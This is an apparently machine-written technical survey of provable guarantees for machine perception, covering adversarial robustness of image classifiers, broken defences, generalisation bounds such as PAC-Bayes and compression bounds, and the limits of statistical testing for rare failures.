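# Provable guarantees of generalisation and security for machine perception

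## What a guarantee for a perception system has to state

Machine perception is the use of software to turn sensor data, such as camera images, sound or radar echoes, into statements about the world, for example that a person is standing in the road, that a scan shows a tumour, or that a speaker asked for the lights to go off. Developers today train most of this software on examples, then test it by counting its mistakes on a collection of inputs with known answers. The test measures how the system did on those inputs, but anyone who has to rely on the system cares about how it will do on the inputs it meets later, which may include some that somebody has prepared to fool it.

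A guarantee is meant to cover those other inputs by proof. It consists of a proved statement about a system's behaviour, the assumptions the proof rests on and, if the statement is statistical, a confidence level. Researchers in learning theory, formal verification (the mathematical checking of software) and computer security have all produced guarantees for perception systems, but they often mean quite different things by the word.

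### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen sends each image, or frame, to a program that reports whether it shows a pedestrian. If the output is yes and the person is close, the car brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source system of this kind, built for a driving simulator, and sets out a complete safety argument for its detector. Real detectors also draw a box around each person, but a yes or no per frame is enough here. *A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* (Chawla, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), which collects open problems in theoretical computer science, lists reliable pedestrian detection by self-driving cars among the challenges still to tackle.

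Developers don't program such a detector rule by rule, because they have no formal definition of "pedestrian" to work from. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that examples have to supply the rest. Some rules do hold, such as the one in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule helps to reject false alarms but is not enough to detect pedestrians. Developers therefore collect frames, have people label them, and run an optimisation procedure that searches for a program whose outputs match the labels.

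The labelled frames are then a poor substitute for a specification, which may cover infinitely many cases. As Salay and Czarnecki point out, a training set is always incomplete and may not be representative, and safety-critical situations tend to be rare.

### Errors, and the distribution behind them

The input space X is the set of all possible inputs. For a camera with 640 × 480 pixels and three colour values per pixel, one input x is a list of 921,600 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each input has a correct label y, in this case "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A neural network is a function h that computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. It consists of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights,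 and there may be many millions of them.

The training set is a list of n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Learning theory assumes that these come from a data distribution D, an unknown probability distribution over pairs of input and label. It also assumes independent sampling: each example is a separate draw from D, unaffected by the others. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive down one street break the second assumption, since each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. Three error rates then need separate names:

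- The true error R(h) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh pair (x, y) from D.
- The training error is the share of the n training examples that h gets wrong.
- The test error is the share that h gets wrong among m further examples that played no part in training.

Nobody can compute the true error exactly because D is unknown. The training error is a poor substitute, since training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A program that stored all the training frames with their labels would have zero training error but be useless on new frames. The test error avoids this problem as long as the test frames are fresh draws from D and no developer has tuned the network on them.

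For safety work, D has to describe the inputs that the car will meet in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines generalisation error by weighting each input by its probability in operation. The resulting error equals the probability that the system fails on a random demand, a measure that safety engineers already use.

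The classic guarantee of learning theory goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, state it in roughly this form:

P( |R(h*) − R(ĥ)| ≤ a ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ĥ is the network that training produced, h* is the best network in the family available to training, and the probability is over the random draw of the training set. The number a is the most by which ĥ may be worse than h*, and δ is the chance of drawing a training set for which the claim fails. The same survey identifies two weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. First, R is an average, so inputs of very low probability hardly affect it. Even a network with zero true error can be wrong on infinitely many inputs if their total probability is zero. Second, the guarantee holds only for D, and an attacker supplies inputs from some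 other distribution.

### Four parts, and three guarantees that sound alike

A guarantee should state four things: the property proved, the inputs for which it holds (on average over a distribution, or for every member of a set), the assumptions, and the confidence. Suppose a supplier advertises the detector as "proved to recognise pedestrians in slightly disturbed images". This claim could refer to at least three different theorems. The figures below are invented for illustration.

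| Guarantee | What is proved | Assumptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | On fresh frames from D with random sensor noise added, the detector errs at most 1% of the time | Test frames are independent draws from D; the car meets D; the noise follows the stated distribution | 99% |
| Single frame | For one particular frame, the answer stays the same whenever no colour value changes by more than 2/255 | The network in the car computes exactly the function in the proof | None needed |
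| Worst case across frames | For at least 90% of fresh frames from D, the answer is correct and stays correct under every change of up to 2/255 per colour value | Test frames are independent draws from D; the car meets D; the network computes the function in the proof | 99% |

A detector can satisfy the random-noise guarantee even if every frame has some tiny alteration that makes the detector miss the pedestrian, because random noise almost never produces that alteration. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) quantifies the general problem: if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

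The single-frame guarantee rules out such alterations for one frame only, and it does not imply that the answer is right. A broken detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" would satisfy it for every frame. The worst-case guarantee across frames is the most useful of the three. It also limits the error under random noise to 10%, provided the noise never exceeds 2/255. It does not cover the remaining frames, or changes as large as 3/255.

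The 99% describes the reliability of the testing procedure, not the chance that the car stops. If many teams each drew their own test frames and applied the same method, at most about one in a hundred would end up with a false statement.

Bensalem and colleagues consider deterministic guarantees, which exclude failure absolutely, infeasible in practice for learned components in an open environment, so they accept statistical ones instead. This is compatible with the "none needed" in the table. A solver can settle a question about a stated set of frames around one given frame, but which frames the camera will record on the street is an empirical question, so some probability of error must remain.

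### Changed inputs and chosen inputs

Generalisation means correct behaviour on fresh inputs from the same source as the training data. Robustness means correct behaviour on changed inputs, whatever the cause, such as rain, a dirty lens or a different camera. Security means correct behaviour when an adversary who knows the defence picks the inputs or tampers with the training data. Success at one does not guarantee success at another, and engineering standards separate them. The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. It covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues followed this standard, so their safety argument for a pedestrian detector, which assembles 34 pieces of evidence, does not cover security.

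An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make the model err. In the usual formal definition, x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x with correct label y if h(x′) ≠ y and the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is at most some small ε. All inputs within that distance form the norm ball of radius ε around x, and the ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so an attacker can alter the whole image a little. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change in one spot leaves less room for changes elsewhere. The definition assumes that a change of this size never alters the correct label. A later section discusses how well norm balls match what real attackers do.

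With the ball fixed, the worst-case counterpart of the true error is

R(h, ε) = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has h(x′) ≠ y )

for a fresh pair (x, y) from D. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary true error, and it can only grow with ε.

The norm ball is one part of a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker of the pedestrian detector may want to cause any error, or only to make it miss pedestrians. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows in full how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century under Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers chosen afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the network's weights. A precise threat model also protects the defender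 from unfair refutation. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, an attack that is small only in the ℓ∞ norm does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence is of little use.

### The record of broken defences

Most defences against adversarial examples have come without a proof. Their designers attacked their own systems with the best methods they knew and reported the remaining accuracy. But R(h, ε) depends on whether *any* harmful x′ exists in the ball, and an attack checks only the candidates on its search path. A successful attack proves that a harmful x′ exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the system's accuracy on the same test images against a perfect attacker. Checking every candidate is infeasible. For the 640 × 480 camera with 256 levels per colour value, an ℓ∞ ball of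 radius 8/255 allows up to 17 choices for each of 921,600 numbers, so the number of possible frames can have more than 1.1 million digits.

Attackers search with the gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each colour value so that the network's loss, a measure of its error, rises fastest. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

x ← Proj( x + α · sign ∇L(x, y) )

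where L is the loss, α a small step size, and Proj pulls the image back into the ball whenever it has left it. A defence that spoils the gradient makes this search fail, and the harmful images are still there.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven of them appeared strong because of spoiled gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, while staying within each defence's own threat model.

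The defences spoiled the gradient in three ways. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 became 1111110000), so the network's output moved in jumps and had no usable gradient. Athalye and his co-authors ran the real encoding forwards but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. The encoding's designers had combined it with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, and had reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

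A second defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over a sample of those choices reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 32.8% to zero. Two more of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, first cleaned up the image with a long chain of computation, through which gradients can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from the claimed 46% to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN was only partly successful, working on 45% of images.

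Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues had excluded two other papers from the same conference because they included proofs.

The obvious remedy was for designers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the particular defence, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from the main conferences, most of which had passed such a test, and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. Often the designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of evaluation cannot be automated.

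That conclusion has since weakened a little. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They gave language-model agents the papers and code of published defences and asked for working attacks. The best agent, using models from early 2025, succeeded on 21% of the real implementations. Its failure on the other 79% does not show that they are secure, because a better attacker might succeed.

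Standard attack software can also overstate robustness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give the network spare output classes. A conventional attack stops once it pushes the image into a spare class and counts this as a success, even though that answer does not harm the defence. The measured robustness is therefore too high. Adversarial training has lasted best among the methods without proofs, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three drawbacks: it scales poorly to large models, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and its protection against one kind of change does not transfer to another.

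## Generalisation bounds computed from the training data

A developer with 50,000 labelled images may want to train on all of them and then use the same images to prove an upper limit on the true error. Because training lowers the error on these images, a generalisation bound adds a correction to the training error. Most of the theory is about how large that correction must be.

### Counting the possible networks

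Suppose first that someone fixed a single classifier h before seeing any of the n training examples. Each example is then a fair trial of h. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits how far luck can flatter it:

P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Here R(h) is the true error and R̂(h) is the error on the n examples. With n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.00005.

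Training picks h after looking at the examples, so the inequality doesn't apply to its result. But suppose training can only return a member of some finite family H, containing |H| classifiers. The chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by t or more cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, |H| · exp(−2nt²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for t gives a statement that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once:

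R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Since it covers every member of H, it covers whichever one training returned.

Any network stored on a computer belongs to a finite family. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 11.7 million weights. At 16 bits each, they have 2^187,200,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 130 million, and with 50,000 images the correction is about 36. The bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 1 would take about 65 million images, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 6.5 billion. With 50,000 images, a correction of 0.1 requires a family small enough that about 180 bytes can specify any member, while ResNet-18 takes up 23 megabytes.

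Many weight settings compute the same function, so counting them overstates the family's variety. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures variety directly for classifiers with two labels. It is the largest number d of inputs that the family can label in all 2^d possible ways. Straight lines in a plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. VC bounds replace ln|H| with a term of order d · ln(n/d), which helps when n is much larger than d. For the usual deep networks, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so it is far above 50,000. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous.

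### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ordinary training can reach most of this variety. It replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with one drawn at random from the ten classes. Standard networks with standard training settings still reached zero training error, even when random noise replaced the pixels. On new images with random labels, any classifier is wrong 90% of the time, because there is no rule to learn.

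This result rules out useful bounds of the form R ≤ R̂ + C in which C depends only on the family of networks, the number of examples and the images, but not on their labels. With random labels, R̂ is 0 and R is 0.9, so C must be at least 0.9. C has the same value with the true labels, so the bound still guarantees nothing better than guessing, however well the network does. The experiment does not rule out useful bounds in which C depends on the labels, the trained weights or the training procedure.

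Norm-based bounds use the size of the trained weights, or the distance training has moved them, instead of the number of weights. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, it multiplies the distance the incoming weights have moved from their starting values by the total size of the outgoing weights, then adds up these products. Apart from this sum, the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of hidden units, and the paper reports values below 100% for networks with far more weights than training examples. No comparable result is available for deep networks. Bazinet and colleagues computed a norm-based bound of 3.8 × 10²¹% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

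### The dispute over uniform convergence

All these bounds limit the gap between true and training error for every classifier in some family at once, a property called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* that for some tasks no choice of family can make such a bound useful.

1. Make the family as small as possible. Keep only the classifiers that the training procedure returns on typical training sets, where the typical sets together have probability at least 1 − δ. Any uniform bound must at least cover these classifiers on these sets.
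2. Choose a task on which the trained classifier h_S, learned from a training set S, has a true error of at most some small ε.
3. Show that each S has a twin S′ that the data distribution produces just as often, and that h_S gets every example in S′ wrong.
4. Because twins are equally probable, for small δ there are sets S such that both S and S′ are typical. The uniform bound must therefore cover h_S on S′.
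5. The true error of h_S is at most ε and its error on S′ is 100%, so the bound on the gap is at least 1 − ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved the third premise for a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label, and a very high-dimensional noise part. Gradient descent produces weights that contain the signal plus a weighted sum of the noise in the training examples. The noise in a fresh input is nearly perpendicular to that sum, so the signal determines the predicted label. The twin is the training set with the sign of the noise reversed in every example. The memorised noise in the weights then causes the classifier to mislabel each of these examples. They found similar behaviour experimentally in a network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

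The argument is valid, but it depends on tasks built to have such twins, and nobody has proved that photographs have them. The last step also concerns a harmless gap, because the classifier's error on S′ is much higher than its true error, while a guarantee has to rule out a sample error much lower than the true error.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) replied with *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They accept that the trained classifier belongs to no fixed family with a tight two-sided bound, and they apply uniform convergence to a different classifier. Alongside the trained ĥ they define a surrogate h̃, for instance by holding some features of the training set fixed and drawing the rest afresh. The expected true error then splits into three parts:

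E[R(ĥ)] = E[R(ĥ) − R(h̃)] + E[R(h̃) − R̂(h̃)] + E[R̂(h̃)]

The surrogate may fit the training data less well, which raises the third part, but it can belong to a family for which the second part is uniformly small. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, this yields a useful bound, so uniform convergence can still be a step in a successful proof. However, the construction relies on knowing the data distribution, and a developer working from photographs does not know it.

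### Prior, posterior and description length

PAC-Bayes bounds give up treating all members of the family alike. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over weight settings. After training, the developer chooses a posterior Q, usually a Gaussian cloud centred on the trained weights. The certified system is a randomised network that draws fresh weights from Q for each input. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

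KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h) / P(h) )

In the form Bazinet and colleagues use, the theorem covers every posterior at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are averages over networks drawn from Q. The theorem holds even if the prior is a bad guess, but the KL term is then large. If Q puts all its probability on one network and P is uniform over the family, the KL term is ln|H|, and the correction for ResNet-18 is again about 36.

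Randomising the weights makes a tighter bound possible. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same spread σ, centred on the starting weights w₀ and the trained weights w, then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ². A larger σ reduces this penalty but adds more noise to the weights, which raises R̂(Q). Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, searched numerically for a posterior Q that minimises the whole bound. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard dataset. For networks with hundreds of thousands of weights or more, the bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the measured errors were about 3%. With random labels the same method gave a bound of 135%, so the KL term captured the difference between real and random labels, which a bound that ignores labels misses.

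The penalty can grow even when the function the network computes stays the same. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this flaw with a single hidden unit that uses the usual non-linear step, which replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying the unit's incoming weight by λ and dividing its outgoing weight by λ leaves the function unchanged, but the KL term grows like λ². They therefore search over all such rescalings for the smallest penalty. In their experiments, this typically cut the KL term to a quarter and halved the bound, and it brought some vacuous bounds below 100%. Measuring divergence between the functions themselves would avoid the problem, but nobody can compute that for a realistic network.

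Compression bounds set the prior by the length of a file. Choose a code in which no complete file is the beginning of another. If ℓ(h) is the length in bits of the file for network h, the prior P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) is legitimate, because these probabilities add up to at most 1. Repeating the union-bound argument with unequal shares of δ gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ℓ(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If a network can be compressed into a short file without much increase in its training error, the bound adds only a small correction to that error. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression to obtain error bounds of 46% on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 99.9% error, so the ImageNet bound was barely informative. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*,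 Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) let training move the weights only within a randomly chosen low-dimensional subspace, then rounded the coordinates to a few values and encoded them. This lowered the bound on MNIST to 11.6% and gave bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) obtained a much lower PAC-Bayes bound, roughly 2.3% on MNIST, but such bounds depend on learning the prior from part of the training data and computing the bound on the rest. This is valid because the prior is independent of the examples used in the bound. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, object that in deep networks the posterior then stays close to the learned prior, so the certificate is in effect a held-out test of the prior. Results from Bazinet and colleagues support this objection. After pretraining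 a network on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, they fitted a posterior with a KL term of only 1.6, compared with more than 5,000 for Dziugaite and Roy, so almost all the learning had taken place during pretraining.

Lampert and colleagues test how much can be proved without holding out any data. They learn the prior by differentially private training, which adds noise at each step so that replacing any one example hardly changes the distribution of the result. They prove a limit on the *max-information*, roughly how strongly the trained weights can depend on the training set, and add it to the KL term as an extra penalty. For a CIFAR-10 network with 13.2 million weights, the bound on the error rate is 75.7%. They believe this is the first non-vacuous result at that size for a practical algorithm without compression or data splitting. However, the noise reduces accuracy so much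 that the certified network misclassifies about 65% of its training images.

### Certificates for the network that is deployed

A car company installs one network with fixed weights, and a theorem about a blurred or compressed relative doesn't cover it. Bazinet and colleagues close this gap with a surrogate, as Negrea and his co-authors did, but one whose behaviour they can measure. If the deployed network f errs on an input, then either the surrogate h errs too or the two give different answers. Hence

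R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) )

Any bound in this section can limit the first term. The second doesn't involve the correct labels, so the team can bound it by counting disagreements on fresh unlabelled images and computing the highest disagreement rate compatible with that count at the chosen confidence.

For a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the best bound was 17.4%, at 99% confidence. Its surrogate was a second network, trained on a random part of the training images and tested on the rest, so the bound relied mostly on a held-out test. A compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35.1%. Its compressed part is about 30 bytes, well within the 180-byte budget calculated earlier, but it was added to a network pretrained on half the data and improved that network little or not at all. The inequality also counts some errors twice. If the surrogate errs on 15% of inputs and f on 6%,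 the two disagree on at least 9%, so the surrogate's error plus the disagreement is at least 24% before any allowance for chance.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest bounds so far for ordinary networks trained from scratch. Its surrogate is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training of its own. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. The classifier finds the k training images whose representations are closest to that of the new image and takes a majority vote of their labels.

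The procedure begins by training the network f on all the data. The team then splits the training set into five folds and trains five further networks, each without one fold. For each of these fold networks it measures three rates:

- the share of the withheld fold that the nearest-neighbour classifier gets wrong
- the share of the withheld fold on which that classifier and the fold network disagree
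- the share of a separate set of unlabelled images on which the fold network and f disagree.

Whenever f errs, at least one of these three things must have happened, so the sum of the true rates limits the true error of f. Each measured rate q first needs a margin for chance, which comes from the binary relative entropy

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The certificate replaces the measured rate q with the largest p for which kl(q‖p) ≤ c. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, c is about 0.0017 for the withheld folds, including a correction for choosing the best fold and the best k afterwards. With this c, a measured rate of 5.7% becomes a bound of 7.2%.

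ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, is certified at 95% confidence to have an error of at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. Its measured test errors are 4.3% and 19.4%. Göring and colleagues list the three terms of the CIFAR-10 bound as 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%. If these are raw rates, adding the margins for chance raises the sum to about 11.7%, which is still below 12.4%. Their claim to the first non-vacuous certificates on CIFAR-100 holds only for unmodified networks with fixed weights, because Lotfi's bound of 94.6% for a compressed network came earlier.

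The unlabelled images in this experiment were the standard test images, whose labels are public. A test-set bound computed with those labels would be below 5%. The experiment's method makes sense only for someone who has fresh images but nobody to label them, and who can train five more networks.

The same paper reports an error bound of 23.1% for ImageNet, but for a different kind of system. The representation comes from DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels, whose weights stay frozen. The certified system is the nearest-neighbour classifier itself, which votes using about 40,000 labelled ImageNet images, and the bound is computed from its errors on about 10,000 others. The last two terms of the certificate drop out, leaving a test-set bound with an allowance for choosing among seven values of k. The measured error was 20.9%. The proof also requires that DINOv2 was fixed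 independently of these images.

| Source | Bound on the error | Certified system | Data beyond the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes: 16–22% | Randomised network | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet: 96.5% | Compressed network | None |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 58.2%; CIFAR-100: 94.6% | Compressed network | None |
| Lampert and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 75.7% | Randomised network with a privately trained prior | None |
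| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 17.4% | Deployed network | Unlabelled images |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 12.4%; CIFAR-100: 44.6% | Deployed network | Unlabelled images |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet: 23.1% | Nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen features | About 10,000 labelled images for evaluation |

### Whether a valid bound explains generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues claimed in their title that a tight enough bound can explain why networks generalise. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt this. They ask whether the value of a bound tracks the network's behaviour. In one test they trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and measured the path norm, which sums products of weights along paths through the network and appears in many norm-based bounds. The test error barely changed between runs, but the path norm fell from about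 100,000 to about 0.1 when they changed the optimiser, and rose above 100,000 again when they reduced the new optimiser's learning rate tenfold.

A common PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. Zhang and Louis found that the KL term in Lotfi's compression bounds stays almost flat as the training set grows. Most of the bound is the compressed network's training error, which is large and rises towards its test error. They conclude that such a bound is tight because it measures how good the compression is, and that it explains little about why the original network generalises.

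None of this makes the bounds false, since a ceiling can be correct even if one of its terms tracks nothing of interest. A buyer who only wants the ceiling needn't care about that term. It can also be reasonable for a measure to change with the optimiser, since the optimiser affects which network training finds. Zhang and Louis accept this when the network's predictions change too, but object to large swings in the measure when they don't. They favour estimating the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. This estimate ranked the three datasets correctly, but the approximation they use to compute it can't reflect the choice of optimiser or the features a network learns.

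Göring's certificate is a more plausible explanation of generalisation, and the team tested it by intervention. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers with an added penalty that pushed the representations of same-class images apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level expected from guessing. The first term of the certificate therefore seems to track something that matters for generalisation. But the experiment used one small type of network and a single random seed, and such a strong penalty may well disrupt more than the arrangement of classes. The paper does not explain why ordinary training produces well-separated classes.

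*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the family of classifiers is rich enough to fit the data in many ways, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained classifier can be close to the true error for all distributions and all learning algorithms. Two distributions can produce the same training set and lead to the same classifier, even though the classifier has found the real rule under the first and agrees with the real rule only on the training examples under the second. The bound is the same for both, so if it is high enough to be true for the second, it is far too high for the first. Even when the bound also depends on the learning algorithm, it must be loose on some distributions if the algorithm does well on certain others.

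Avoiding this problem requires an assumption about the data, but a proof based on one is still missing. It would need a condition that natural photographs satisfy and randomly labelled ones violate, and that a developer can check on a sample. The proof would have to show that, under this condition, ordinary training on n examples returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network with fixed weights whose true error is below a number computed from those n examples alone. For Göring's certificate, it would have to derive limits on all three rates from the condition and the training procedure, without withheld folds or extra images. The bound on true error would also have to be within a few percentage points of the measured error on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

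## Guarantees from held-out tests, and the problem of rare failures

A developer who keeps some labelled images out of training can get a tight upper limit on the true error without any theory of why networks generalise. After training, the developer draws m fresh examples from D and counts the network's mistakes.

### The binomial bound

If the true error is p, each test example is an independent trial that goes wrong with probability p. The probability of at most k errors is

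F(k; m, p) = Σ C(m, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(m−i), summed over i = 0, …, k

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of m. Having counted k errors, the team reports the largest p for which F(k; m, p) is still at least δ. This report is too low only if the count came out so small that F(k; m, p) < δ at the true p. Let k* be the largest such count. The chance of seeing k* errors or fewer is F(k*; m, p), which is less than δ by the choice of k*. The reported limit therefore holds with confidence at least 1 − δ.

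This argument doesn't depend on the number of weights or on access to them, so it works equally well for a network with a trillion weights or one that the tester can only query from outside. It requires that the network was fixed before the test examples were drawn, that the examples are independent, and that D matches the inputs the network meets in use.

Suppose the network makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images. At 95% confidence the bound is 1.18%, against a measured error of 1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give only 2.2% here, because it ignores the fact that counts vary less when errors are rare. With no errors at all, F(0; m, p) = (1 − p)^m, and setting this to 0.05 gives

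p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

This is the "rule of three". Ten thousand images without a mistake show that the true error is below about 0.03%.

Choosing a model by its test result weakens the guarantee, but not by much if the candidates were fixed in advance. For 1,000 candidates, the union bound divides δ by 1,000, which raises the upper limit on the error rate after 100 errors from 1.18% to about 1.45%. If the team keeps redesigning its network in response to test results, this correction no longer covers every network it might have built, and the team needs new test images.

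### What a bound from training data adds

For most buyers, training-data bounds add little to a held-out test. Even Göring's certificate for CIFAR-10 was more than twice as high as a test-set bound for the same network would have been. Training-data bounds are useful when labels are so scarce that setting some aside for testing would noticeably harm the network. A company can't avoid that harm by testing first and then retraining on everything, because the certificate applies only to the network it tested. PAC-Bayes bounds also hold for every posterior at once, so a developer can keep adjusting the network with the same data. A good training-data bound might also one day explain why a training method works, which a count of errors can't do.

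Neither approach helps with very rare failures. If a type of scene makes up slightly less than 3/n of all inputs, a sample of n examples misses it entirely more than 5% of the time, and then the data contain no information about the correct answer for such scenes. Any bound that assumes nothing about D has to allow for that possibility.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Safety engineers often need failure rates far below 0.03%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, the probability of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure.

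Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a case ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs per second, the program may fail on at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. The expected wait for one failure is about 1.1 million years on one test machine, and 114 years on 10,000 machines. Faster testing helps only if the real system receives inputs rarely. If a system gets one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years. Faster testing doesn't help with a camera, which produces many frames a second.

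Repairing faults as they show up doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive stages of bug removal. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 removals, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long failure-free run can rule this out. This is a bigger problem for neural networks, since retraining may change a network's answer on any input.

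Cars have a less demanding target. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used American figures for 2013 to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims about human-level safety.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at most the human one, shown by a run without any | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
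| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
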